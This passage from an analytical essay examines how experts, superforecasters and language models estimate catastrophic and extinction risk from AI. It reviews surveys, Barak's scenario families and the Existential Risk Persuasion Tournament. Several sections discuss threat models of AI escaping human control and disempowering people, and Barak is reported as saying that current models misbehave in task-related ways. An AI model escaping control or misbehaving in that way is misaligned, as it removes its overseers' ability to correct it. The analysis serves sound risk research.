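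Other analysts who start from the end state define it more broadly. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes futures in which almost everyone dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also covers irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and the reasons attempts at recovery might fail. Working backwards therefore makes extreme outcomes look most remote when the analyst counts only complete extinction.

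### The case for undramatic futures

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the assumption that AI will soon become a superintelligent actor in its own right. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but over decades. They argue that better AI methods must first become useful products, and that people must then reorganise their work around those products, which is slow because institutions, laws and habits change slowly.

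If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a sudden jump in what AI can do would not necessarily make it suddenly more powerful. People would have time to limit what AI systems are allowed to control, and the main dangers would be more familiar, such as inequality and the concentration of power. They therefore favour policies that make society more resilient in many possible futures over drastic measures designed for one.

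A future in which AI spreads slowly is easy to neglect because it has no turning point to write about. *AI 2027* shows companies struggling to use unreliable AI agents in 2025, but in Alexander's summary most of the economy is automated by about 2029. The disagreement over how fast AI will spread is mainly about whether it can remove the obstacles to its own adoption, for example by building robots or managing a business's reorganisation. Past technologies could not do this, so their slow spread is an imperfect guide to how fast AI will spread.

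The early evidence does not clearly favour slow adoption. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than in *AI 2027*, which suggests customers were at least as willing to pay for AI as the scenario assumed. But paying for an AI tool is very different from letting it control a power grid, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for uses where mistakes are dangerous.

### Barak's families of bad outcomes

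A broader list of scenarios appears in Boaz Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, imagines that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and asks what could have caused it. He describes five overlapping families of scenarios:

- People use AI to cause a catastrophe, for instance with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
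- AI systems escape human control and disempower or harm people on a vast scale.
- A small group uses AI to take power in a democracy.
- AI shifts the balance of power towards authoritarian countries.
- Many smaller failures combine into a "hot mess" with no single cause.

The last family is a residual category, since it includes both "none of the above" and "all of the above". The students in the fault-tree experiment put too little probability in theirs, but Barak guesses that if things went badly, the result would be a hot mess. He also gives an example, in which job losses turn the public against AI and a terrorist attack leads the American government to restrict new models. Secret development then drives a race with China, until one side strikes first. Like Bales's polycrisis, this scenario doesn't require a power-seeking AI system.

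Barak finds *AI 2027* more realistic than stories in which one system suddenly escapes, because it describes a gradual sequence of events within plausible institutions. But he thinks recent experience has made its scenario less likely. Current models misbehave in ways related to the task they were given, and he sees little sign that they secretly pursue unrelated long-term goals. He does not rule out that more capable models will, and expects warning signs if they do.

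The catalogue is a limited guide to the full distribution of outcomes. Barak attaches no probabilities to the families, and they overlap, so one couldn't simply add up separate estimates for each. He thinks a good outcome is more likely than not, but his question assumes a bad one, so good outcomes appear only in his opening list of possible benefits.

It is most useful in practice for showing how preparing for one extreme outcome can make another more likely. Restricting the best models to governments and a few trusted companies might keep them away from terrorists, but it would also help a small group concentrate power. An analyst who had studied only the terrorist attack would conclude that the restriction simply improved safety.

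## Surveys of AI experts

Barak attached no probabilities to his five families of failure. Surveys of experts do collect probabilities. Some ask for one overall probability of catastrophe, while others describe particular scenarios or risks and ask about each. If describing a danger makes it seem more likely, surveys about named risks should imply a higher total. If people neglect unlisted dangers, their answers to those surveys should also leave too little probability for them.

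### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from October 2023. The team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Their answers may not reflect their current views. The same team ran another survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

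For one question, the researchers had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). Sixty-four percent gave both extremes a probability above zero. About 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. Academics' median probability was 10 percent for the extremely good outcome and 5 percent for the extremely bad one. The answers cover the extremely good outcome because the question listed it, which few surveys of AI risk do.

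The researchers also answered one of three questions about extinction. The most general question was about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

A minority of very high answers pulled the mean far above the median, as the one disastrous year did in the earlier example. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. A headline that gives only the median therefore hides a large minority who think the danger is severe. This is summary loss, but the lost information is disagreement between people rather than any one person's uncertainty.

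### How the wording changed the answers

Grace's team assigned the three extinction questions at random, so differences between the answers most likely come from the wording.

| What AI might do | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

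The question about losing control covers only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its answers should be no higher than those to the general question. But in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median was 10 percent for the question about losing control and 5 percent for the general one. The gap between the 2023 means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

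Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in Istanbul, but the effect is much weaker here. Naming the cause raised the mean by about a fifth, while adding a Russian invasion more than tripled the Istanbul estimate. Loss of control is a familiar worry among AI researchers, so many of them had probably already thought of it and learned little from seeing it named.

Researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9 percent when they had to divide their probability among five outcomes, but they gave extinction or disempowerment 14 to 19 percent when they considered it alone. If anything, the first figure should be higher, because the five-outcome question assumed that very capable machines would arrive. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is true of the medians, but the difference in means suggests that listing the alternatives lowers the probability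 researchers give the extreme outcome, as support theory predicts.

Wording had its largest effect on dates. One group of researchers was asked when machines would be able to outperform humans at every *task*, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Another group was asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, and their forecast gave a 50 percent chance only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, but the second group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues think that considering these examples may have pushed the forecast back, though respondents may also have interpreted the questions differently. If the examples were responsible, thinking about obstacles in detail made an extreme outcome seem more remote.

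It is also unclear how literally to take an answer of 5 percent. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower after they saw the odds of other rare events. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents were confused in this way. Someone who meant one in a million would probably write 0 or 1 percent, and researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't.

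The group is less sure what respondents had in mind. Its question covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and some wrote about disasters other than extinction. Kryś had the same worry about overall estimates of cyber risk.

Only 15 percent of those contacted took part, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. But the invitation did not mention risk, and the median answer among respondents who had thought little about the subject was also 5 percent.

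### Familiarity with safety arguments

If detailed accounts of AI danger change people's estimates, experts who know those accounts should answer differently from experts who do not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers. Only 21 percent knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as self-preservation. The less familiar people were with the idea, the more they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated.

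That relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. The difference looks larger for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that subject well, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

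Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Causation could just as plausibly run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers. The sample included about ten safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme. Asked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6, while academics averaged 3.3. A small group of specialists who differ that much from everyone else could produce much of the correlation between scepticism and unfamiliarity with the research.

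Field also ran an experiment that bears more directly on threat models. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. The first was computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the worry about AI systems with the wrong goals. The second was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The third was an older warning about technology in general, and the fourth, included for comparison, was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

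Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario had no clear advantage over the news article. One participant dismissed a passage as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". These results count against the idea that a vivid story easily sways experts. However, only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also measured participants' agreement with statements, not the probabilities they assigned.

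A longer presentation had more effect on a different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after a one-hour event where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction and Kestin raised counterarguments. It adapted the general question from the 2023 survey, asking people to assume that AI companies go largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

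Almost all of the rise came from people who did not consider themselves experts. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the pattern fits the laboratory evidence that detail raises an estimate mainly when it is new to the person judging.

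### Probability left for unlisted scenarios

In 2021, researchers contacted 135 people working on AI safety and governance for a survey, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and divided the probability among five well-known scenarios and a sixth option, "other scenarios". The share they gave to the sixth option shows how much probability they left for dangers that nobody had described to them.

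The residual category had the highest median, at 20 percent, and the highest mean, at 25 percent. Each of the five named scenarios had a median between 10 and 12.5 percent and a mean between 15 and 18 percent. Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind. Most of these had no public write-up, and the rest had received less attention than the five named scenarios.

In the fault-tree experiments, students gave too little probability to the residual category. These specialists seem to have avoided that error, perhaps because they knew how young the field was. Nobody knows the correct share, however, so 25 percent could still be too low. Carlsmith gave a similar share of the risk, between 17 and 29 percent, to routes outside his six premises (one percentage point out of a total of 6, or two out of 7).

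The survey's broad definition may also account for some of the 25 percent. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Read literally, this includes a nuclear war that a safe AI system, built in time, would have prevented. The survey's designers accepted they should have been clearer, but doubted that many respondents had thought of such cases.

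Respondents disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, and 77 percent of respondents gave 5 percent or less to at least one scenario. Each respondent divided 100 percent among six options, but the medians for those options add up to only 70 to 82.5 percent. The missing probability comes mostly from respondents who strongly favoured one scenario, because a median gives no extra weight to extreme answers. A risk model built directly from the medians would therefore leave out 17.5 to 30 percent of the probability.

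In three of the five scenarios, powerful AI systems with the wrong goals took control of the future, and the median respondent gave these three a total probability of 50 percent. By that estimate, a research programme that modelled only such takeovers would miss half of the catastrophes.

The best known of the three was a scenario associated with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they now thought it less likely than when they entered the field. They may have learned of reasons to doubt it, or they may have shifted some of its probability to rival scenarios as the list of those grew. The fault-tree experiments give reason to expect such a shift, but the survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

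### MIT's study of 24 risks

In late 2025, the Delphi study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed 272 experts on a much longer list of risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They could revise their answers in two further rounds.

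Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a civilisation to things such as democracy or privacy. If organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 percent chance of reaching that level. These were the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 |
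|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the figures for dangerous capabilities and for cyberattacks and weapons both fell to about 12 percent, but all 24 risks stayed at 5 percent or more. As defined in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, these risks include exposure to toxic content and AI systems that are less accurate for some groups of people. These are real harms, but a 5 percent chance that each becomes a catastrophe within five years, even with safeguards, seems high.

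The format may be partly responsible. An expert with no idea what to expect might spread the points evenly, which would put 20 percent on catastrophe. Even a slight pull toward an even split would keep the estimate for any risk from being near zero, much as the sampling theory of judgement predicts. The choice of raters may also have mattered. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that people who specialise in a danger may be especially worried about it.

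The financial threshold for a catastrophe may be lower than the word suggests. The research team first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion over five years because some risks already do $10 billion of damage in a year. The higher threshold still averages only $20 billion a year, and the FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. AI did not cause all of those losses, but an expert who added up five years of AI-related fraud could reach the threshold without imagining anything extraordinary.

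The survey's highest category, catastrophic harm, includes both a loss of $100 billion and the extinction of humanity. A risk with a 10 percent chance of the first and almost no chance of the second would therefore look the same as one with a 10 percent chance of the second. The experts also disagreed most about how much probability to assign to this category. The best outcome they could choose was negligible harm, so they had no way to indicate that AI would bring great benefits.

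### From 18 risks to one probability

How likely is it, on these figures, that at least one catastrophe happens? The Delphi study did not ask, and it warns that the catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each have a 10 percent chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.9^{18}\approx 0.85$$

or 85 percent. If the same event would bring about all 18, the chance is only 10 percent. Most of that range is still open if the risks merely share a cause. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that society handles AI badly, in which case each risk has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, and that otherwise each has a 2.5 percent chance. Each risk still has a 10 percent chance overall.

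| How the 18 risks are related | At least one catastrophe | At least five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 85% | 3% |
| Shared cause, as in the example | 49% | 18% |
| Complete overlap | 10% | 10% |

If the risks share a cause, an analyst who assumes they are independent will therefore overestimate the chance of at least one catastrophe and underestimate the chance of many at once. The analyst will also underestimate the chance of escaping all 18, which is 15 percent if the risks are independent and 51 percent in the example with a shared cause.

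The definitions suggest a lot of overlap. Suppose two companies race to release new models, regulators fail to keep up, and a terrorist group uses one of the models to make a biological weapon. This single disaster could count under competition, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and cyberattacks and weapons. Competition and governance failure are mainly causes of other harms, so giving them separate probabilities partly double-counts the same catastrophes.

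Even if the risks overlap completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot fall to 10 percent, because it must be at least as large as the chance of the most likely one, which the panel put at 21.5 percent. If the risks are independent, the chance is about 93 percent, using the published figures for the five risks in the earlier table, 10 percent for another 13 and 5 percent for the remaining six. The study is therefore compatible with anything from roughly one in five to near certainty, and the total depends more on how the risks overlap than on any of the 24 estimates.

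### Comparison with one overall question

Another panel's overall estimate is below that range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert on its LEAP panel gave a 62 percent chance of a major harm event due to AI by 2050, and a 25 percent chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly a 16 percent chance by 2031.

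This appears to support the claim that describing dangers in detail leads people to overestimate them. But the LEAP question also set a much lower threshold for deaths than MIT's (50 instead of a million) and the same $100 billion threshold for damage. If the two panels think alike, LEAP's answer should therefore be higher.

But the surveys differ in other ways that push MIT's figures up. MIT counted damage to democracy, rights and privacy, and gradual harms such as inequality, whereas LEAP asked about an event that kills people or destroys wealth. MIT's experts also assumed no new measures against AI risks, while LEAP's could take into account how governments and companies might respond. MIT's experts rated dangers in their own specialities, which may be the ones that worry them most.

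MIT published means and LEAP published medians, and that difference alone could explain the gap. In the 2023 survey, the mean answer to the general extinction question was more than three times the median. If MIT's answers were equally skewed, the median for dangerous capabilities would be about 7 percent, well below LEAP's 16 percent. LEAP's figure is also the product of two medians rather than an answer experts gave, and it may differ from the median of the experts' own products.

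The comparison is consistent with an unpacking effect but is weak evidence for one. A better test would randomly split one panel in two. Half would give one probability for any AI catastrophe by a certain date, and the other half would rate 24 named risks and then estimate the probability that at least one happens. Using the same threshold and kind of average for both halves would isolate the effect of the list.

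### Estimates from 241 language models

Surveys of human experts seldom measure how further thought changes a person's uncertainty range. In November 2026, Kauk put the general extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a range meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing it, and the most likely cause. To vary the amount of thought, Kauk ran every model at each of its reasoning settings, from none to the maximum, and repeated each run five times.

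The models' median estimate was 10 percent, twice the researchers' 2023 median, but the models' estimates varied far less. The middle 90 percent of them ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. Estimates from newer models varied even less. SaferAI's simulated cybersecurity experts also had thinner tails than the real ones, but a single model simulated all of them. Kauk's result shows that even hundreds of different models do not reproduce the range of human opinion.

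The models' answers also agreed about the cause. At default settings, 88 percent of answers named loss of control over AI, and almost none named malicious use. The models had to pick one of four causes, with no "other" option. Even so, their answers differ sharply from those of the 2021 specialists, who gave about a quarter of the probability to scenarios outside their list. A company that used language models to decide which threat models to write would probably get many versions of the same one.

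The models' answers are not independent judgements, because the models have probably learned from the same published surveys. Of their explanations, 18 percent mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk also used only one English version of the question, and the 2023 survey shows how much wording can matter.

More reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimates but widened their ranges, mostly towards higher risk. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper limit was 1.5 percentage points lower with no reasoning and 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting. The lower limit was slightly higher without reasoning.

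These shifts are small. Kauk did not analyse the reasoning, so it is unclear whether the models worked through detailed scenarios or just became more cautious. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, also gave higher upper limits, but their best estimates were higher too. Nearly all of the change from reasoning was in the range, so a survey that asked only for a best estimate would have missed it.

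## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had forecasters work on questions about extinction for four months, explain their answers in writing and try to change one another's minds. People who answer surveys on the subject usually do so once, alone and without having to defend their estimates. The months of discussion should have raised estimates of extreme outcomes if vivid arguments inflate them, and should have brought participants closer together if careful argument corrects errors in both directions.

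### Four stages of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 forecasters were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risks or climate change. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described it in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The experts had all volunteered for a four-month project, so they were not a random sample of their fields.

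Everyone first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw what other teams had predicted. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage. Everyone answered the questions about human extinction and mass death, and each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as spending on AI experiments.

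Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation. Teammates voted for the most useful comments, and the organisers paid the winners cash prizes. The quality of the explanations varied a lot. Karger recalled an expert who cited a philosopher's published estimates, and a superforecaster who replied that this was only one person's opinion. Neither made any progress. In other exchanges, forecasters changed their estimates after someone pointed out a fact they had missed.

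### Medians for AI and for all causes

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports the final medians. "Experts" here means only the 30 or so AI specialists among the 80 experts.

| What AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
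| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Participants also estimated the total risk from all causes by 2100. Experts from every field gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction, while superforecasters gave 9 and 1 percent. These totals include nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, so they are not estimates of the risk from AI alone.

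The two groups disagreed most about the least likely outcomes. For 2100, the AI experts' median was about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. For 2030, it was 35 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 200 times for extinction. Estimates of the least likely outcomes therefore depend heavily on which group's forecasts are used.

The superforecasters' answers show no sign of the inflated totals that doctors produced when they judged outcomes separately. The sum of their median probabilities for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and non-human causes such as asteroids is about 0.47 percent, less than half of the 1 percent they gave for extinction from any cause. They may have been allowing for other dangers, but the median of a total can also exceed the sum of the medians when answers are very uneven, and the pathogen figures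 came from a separate survey after the tournament.

Superforecasters also thought extremely fast economic growth was less likely than AI experts did. They put the chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100 at 2 to 3 percent, compared with the experts' 25 percent. Growth that fast would probably make people enormously richer, so superforecasters were more doubtful than the experts about extremely good outcomes as well as extremely bad ones. They still expected AI to keep advancing, and their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060, only 14 years after the experts' date of 2046.

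### How far debate moved the forecasts

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 6 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.5 percent. By the end, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

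Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash". He also warned against reading much into the experts' lower figure. News during those months may have reassured them, and many more experts than superforecasters dropped out, which makes changes over time hard to interpret.

Even so, months of detailed discussion did not raise the experts' estimates. Many of the experts already knew the arguments, so this fits the laboratory finding that detail raises an estimate mainly when it is new. The result doesn't show that detail lowers estimates, because the experts also heard from sceptics.

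Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked mainly for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because none of them would live to be embarrassed by their long-range forecasts. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other forecasters would be. This explanation could apply to sceptics too, since a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.0001 percent is no more likely to live to be embarrassed by it.

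The medians don't show how widely forecasters within each group disagreed. The superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was one in a million, but the standard deviation of their answers was 2.6 percentage points. One answer of about 24 percent among 88 would produce that spread if all the others were close to zero, and would raise the mean to about 0.28 percent, nearly 3,000 times the median.

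The AI experts also differed widely among themselves. The organisers asked participants to predict what other people would forecast, and the five AI experts who did so most accurately gave a median of 0.24 percent for AI-caused extinction by 2100. That is less than a tenth of the 3 percent median for all the AI experts, and lower than the median for all the superforecasters. Five people are too few to support much of a conclusion beyond the fact that the experts disagreed.

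### Percentages and one-in-X odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median estimates were 2 percent for AI-caused extinction by 2100 and 5 percent for extinction from any cause, which put them between the superforecasters and the experts.

In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the chance of extinction as "1 in X". Nobody had offered a new argument about AI, but the median estimate for AI-caused extinction fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than before. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

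Many people seem to have a rough sense that extinction is very unlikely and then pick a number that looks small in the format they are given. On a percentage scale, that might be 1 or 2 percent, which looks enormous next to a list that includes odds of 1 in 10 million. When the institute ran another survey without the least likely examples, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything else shown.

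The experiment does not show which answer is closer to the truth. It also changed the examples and the format together, so the examples alone might have caused the drop. Examples can improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then raised this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the odds for lightning. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. But Rodriguez could reason about how stings compare with lightning, and nobody has a similar comparison for human extinction.

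Karger's team had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts by the time of the interview. Superforecasters would probably be less affected, since they had already used numbers as small as 0.0001 percent without prompting. The effect on experts is harder to predict. If their 3 percent estimate is partly a product of the percentage scale, the risk could be far lower, and no amount of debate between the groups would have exposed the problem.

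### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score if they state what they really believe. A common one is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is $p$, someone who says $f$ should expect to score worse than someone who says $p$ by

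$$(p-f)^2$$

Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 3 percent and a forecaster says 0.3 percent. The expected penalty is $(0.03-0.003)^2$, or about 0.0007. A nearly correct forecast of 50 percent, when the true chance is 52.7 percent, receives the same penalty, even though the first forecast understated the danger tenfold.

The logarithmic score is stricter about small probabilities. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and the expected penalty is

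$$p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

The forecaster who says 0.3 percent incurs a logarithmic penalty of about 0.04, which is 29 times the penalty for saying 50 percent instead of 52.7 percent. But changing the scoring rule does not solve the whole problem, as the scores for each outcome show.

| Score (lower is better) | Says 3% | Says 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, no catastrophe | 0.0009 | 0.000009 |
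| Brier, catastrophe | 0.941 | 0.994 |
| Brier, expected | 0.0291 | 0.0298 |
| Logarithmic, no catastrophe | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| Logarithmic, catastrophe | 3.51 | 5.81 |
| Logarithmic, expected | 0.135 | 0.177 |

The forecaster who said 0.3 percent gets the better score under both rules whenever the catastrophe does not happen, which is 97 percent of the time. With 20 independent questions of this kind, there is a 54 percent chance that none of the catastrophes happens. The worse forecaster is therefore more likely than not to finish ahead, and could build an excellent record by understating every rare danger.

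Scoring rules cannot work in the usual way for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect a reward. Even for survivable events, few people would work harder today for a small bonus in 2100. The organisers set aside money to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For the long-run questions, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the forecasts of superforecasters and experts.

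The institute's researchers had tested reciprocal scoring on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. Some participants earned money for accuracy, some for predicting what superforecasters would say, and some had no incentive. Both kinds of reward improved accuracy by about the same amount. But under reciprocal scoring, someone who notices an extreme risk that everybody else has missed gains nothing by reporting it, because the other forecasts will not reflect it. The published medians mostly avoid this problem because they come from a separate question that asked for people's own beliefs and carried no such reward.

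Before the tournament began, the organisers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for long-term ones.

In a harsher criticism in 2022, Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, and several colleagues accused superforecasting researchers of claiming that contests could produce survival functions, another name for the exceedance curves that Kaplan and Garrick used to define risk. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that this "never was the goal". They had designed their research to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities, which required questions that resolved quickly. They considered the two approaches complementary because superforecasters try to predict events without raising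 many false alarms, while Taleb will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a systemic danger.

That is a reasonable defence of the earlier tournaments, but the 2022 tournament did ask superforecasters about very unlikely outcomes. Their skill at forecasting these is largely untested. As Karger acknowledged, most research on good forecasting uses questions whose true probabilities lie between 20 and 80 percent.

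### The case for trusting superforecasters

Superforecasters have at least shown good calibration on ordinary questions, so events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. In building that record, they have learned how often dramatic predictions fail. Most AI experts have never had their forecasts scored this way, and people who already fear AI may be more likely to make a career of studying its dangers.

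The superforecasters also had reasons for their low estimates. In Hadshar's summary of the debates, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. RAND later reached similar conclusions about how hard extinction would be. The other side in the debates replied that an AI system might invent new methods and might need to succeed only once.

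Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability, about 0.004 percent, of extinction by 2100 from non-human causes such as asteroids. Scientists have a long record of asteroid impacts, so forecasters could start from a base rate. The agreement suggests that the experts do not exaggerate every danger and that superforecasters do not dismiss every one. The groups disagreed when they had no base rate and had to decide how much weight to give an argument. A habit of distrusting dramatic stories protects superforecasters from a large error if the argument about AI is wrong, but leads them to miss the catastrophe if it is right.

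### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. For four AI questions, it gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

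| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models lay behind all four events, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. Both groups had treated rapid AI progress as a tail outcome, and it happened within three years.

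Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not simply have a habit of expecting too little change. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. A rule that assumes no change would also put the chance of extinction at zero every year, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence of skill at judging catastrophes.

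The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and how worried they were about the risks by 2100.

The study is therefore better evidence about the speed of AI progress than about its dangers. Anyone whose low estimate of the risk depended on slow progress should now raise it. Someone who expected rapid progress but thought extinction would be physically difficult has learned much less, since an AI system winning a gold medal in mathematics doesn't show that one could kill people in every remote settlement. The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030, when the organisers can check whether accuracy over five to eight years is a better guide.

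### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Scott Alexander, the blogger who later worked on *AI 2027*, suggested that many participants in the tournament had never properly engaged with the arguments about AI extinction because they had a dozen other questions to consider. The institute tested this explanation in a smaller project in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism community.

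The participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

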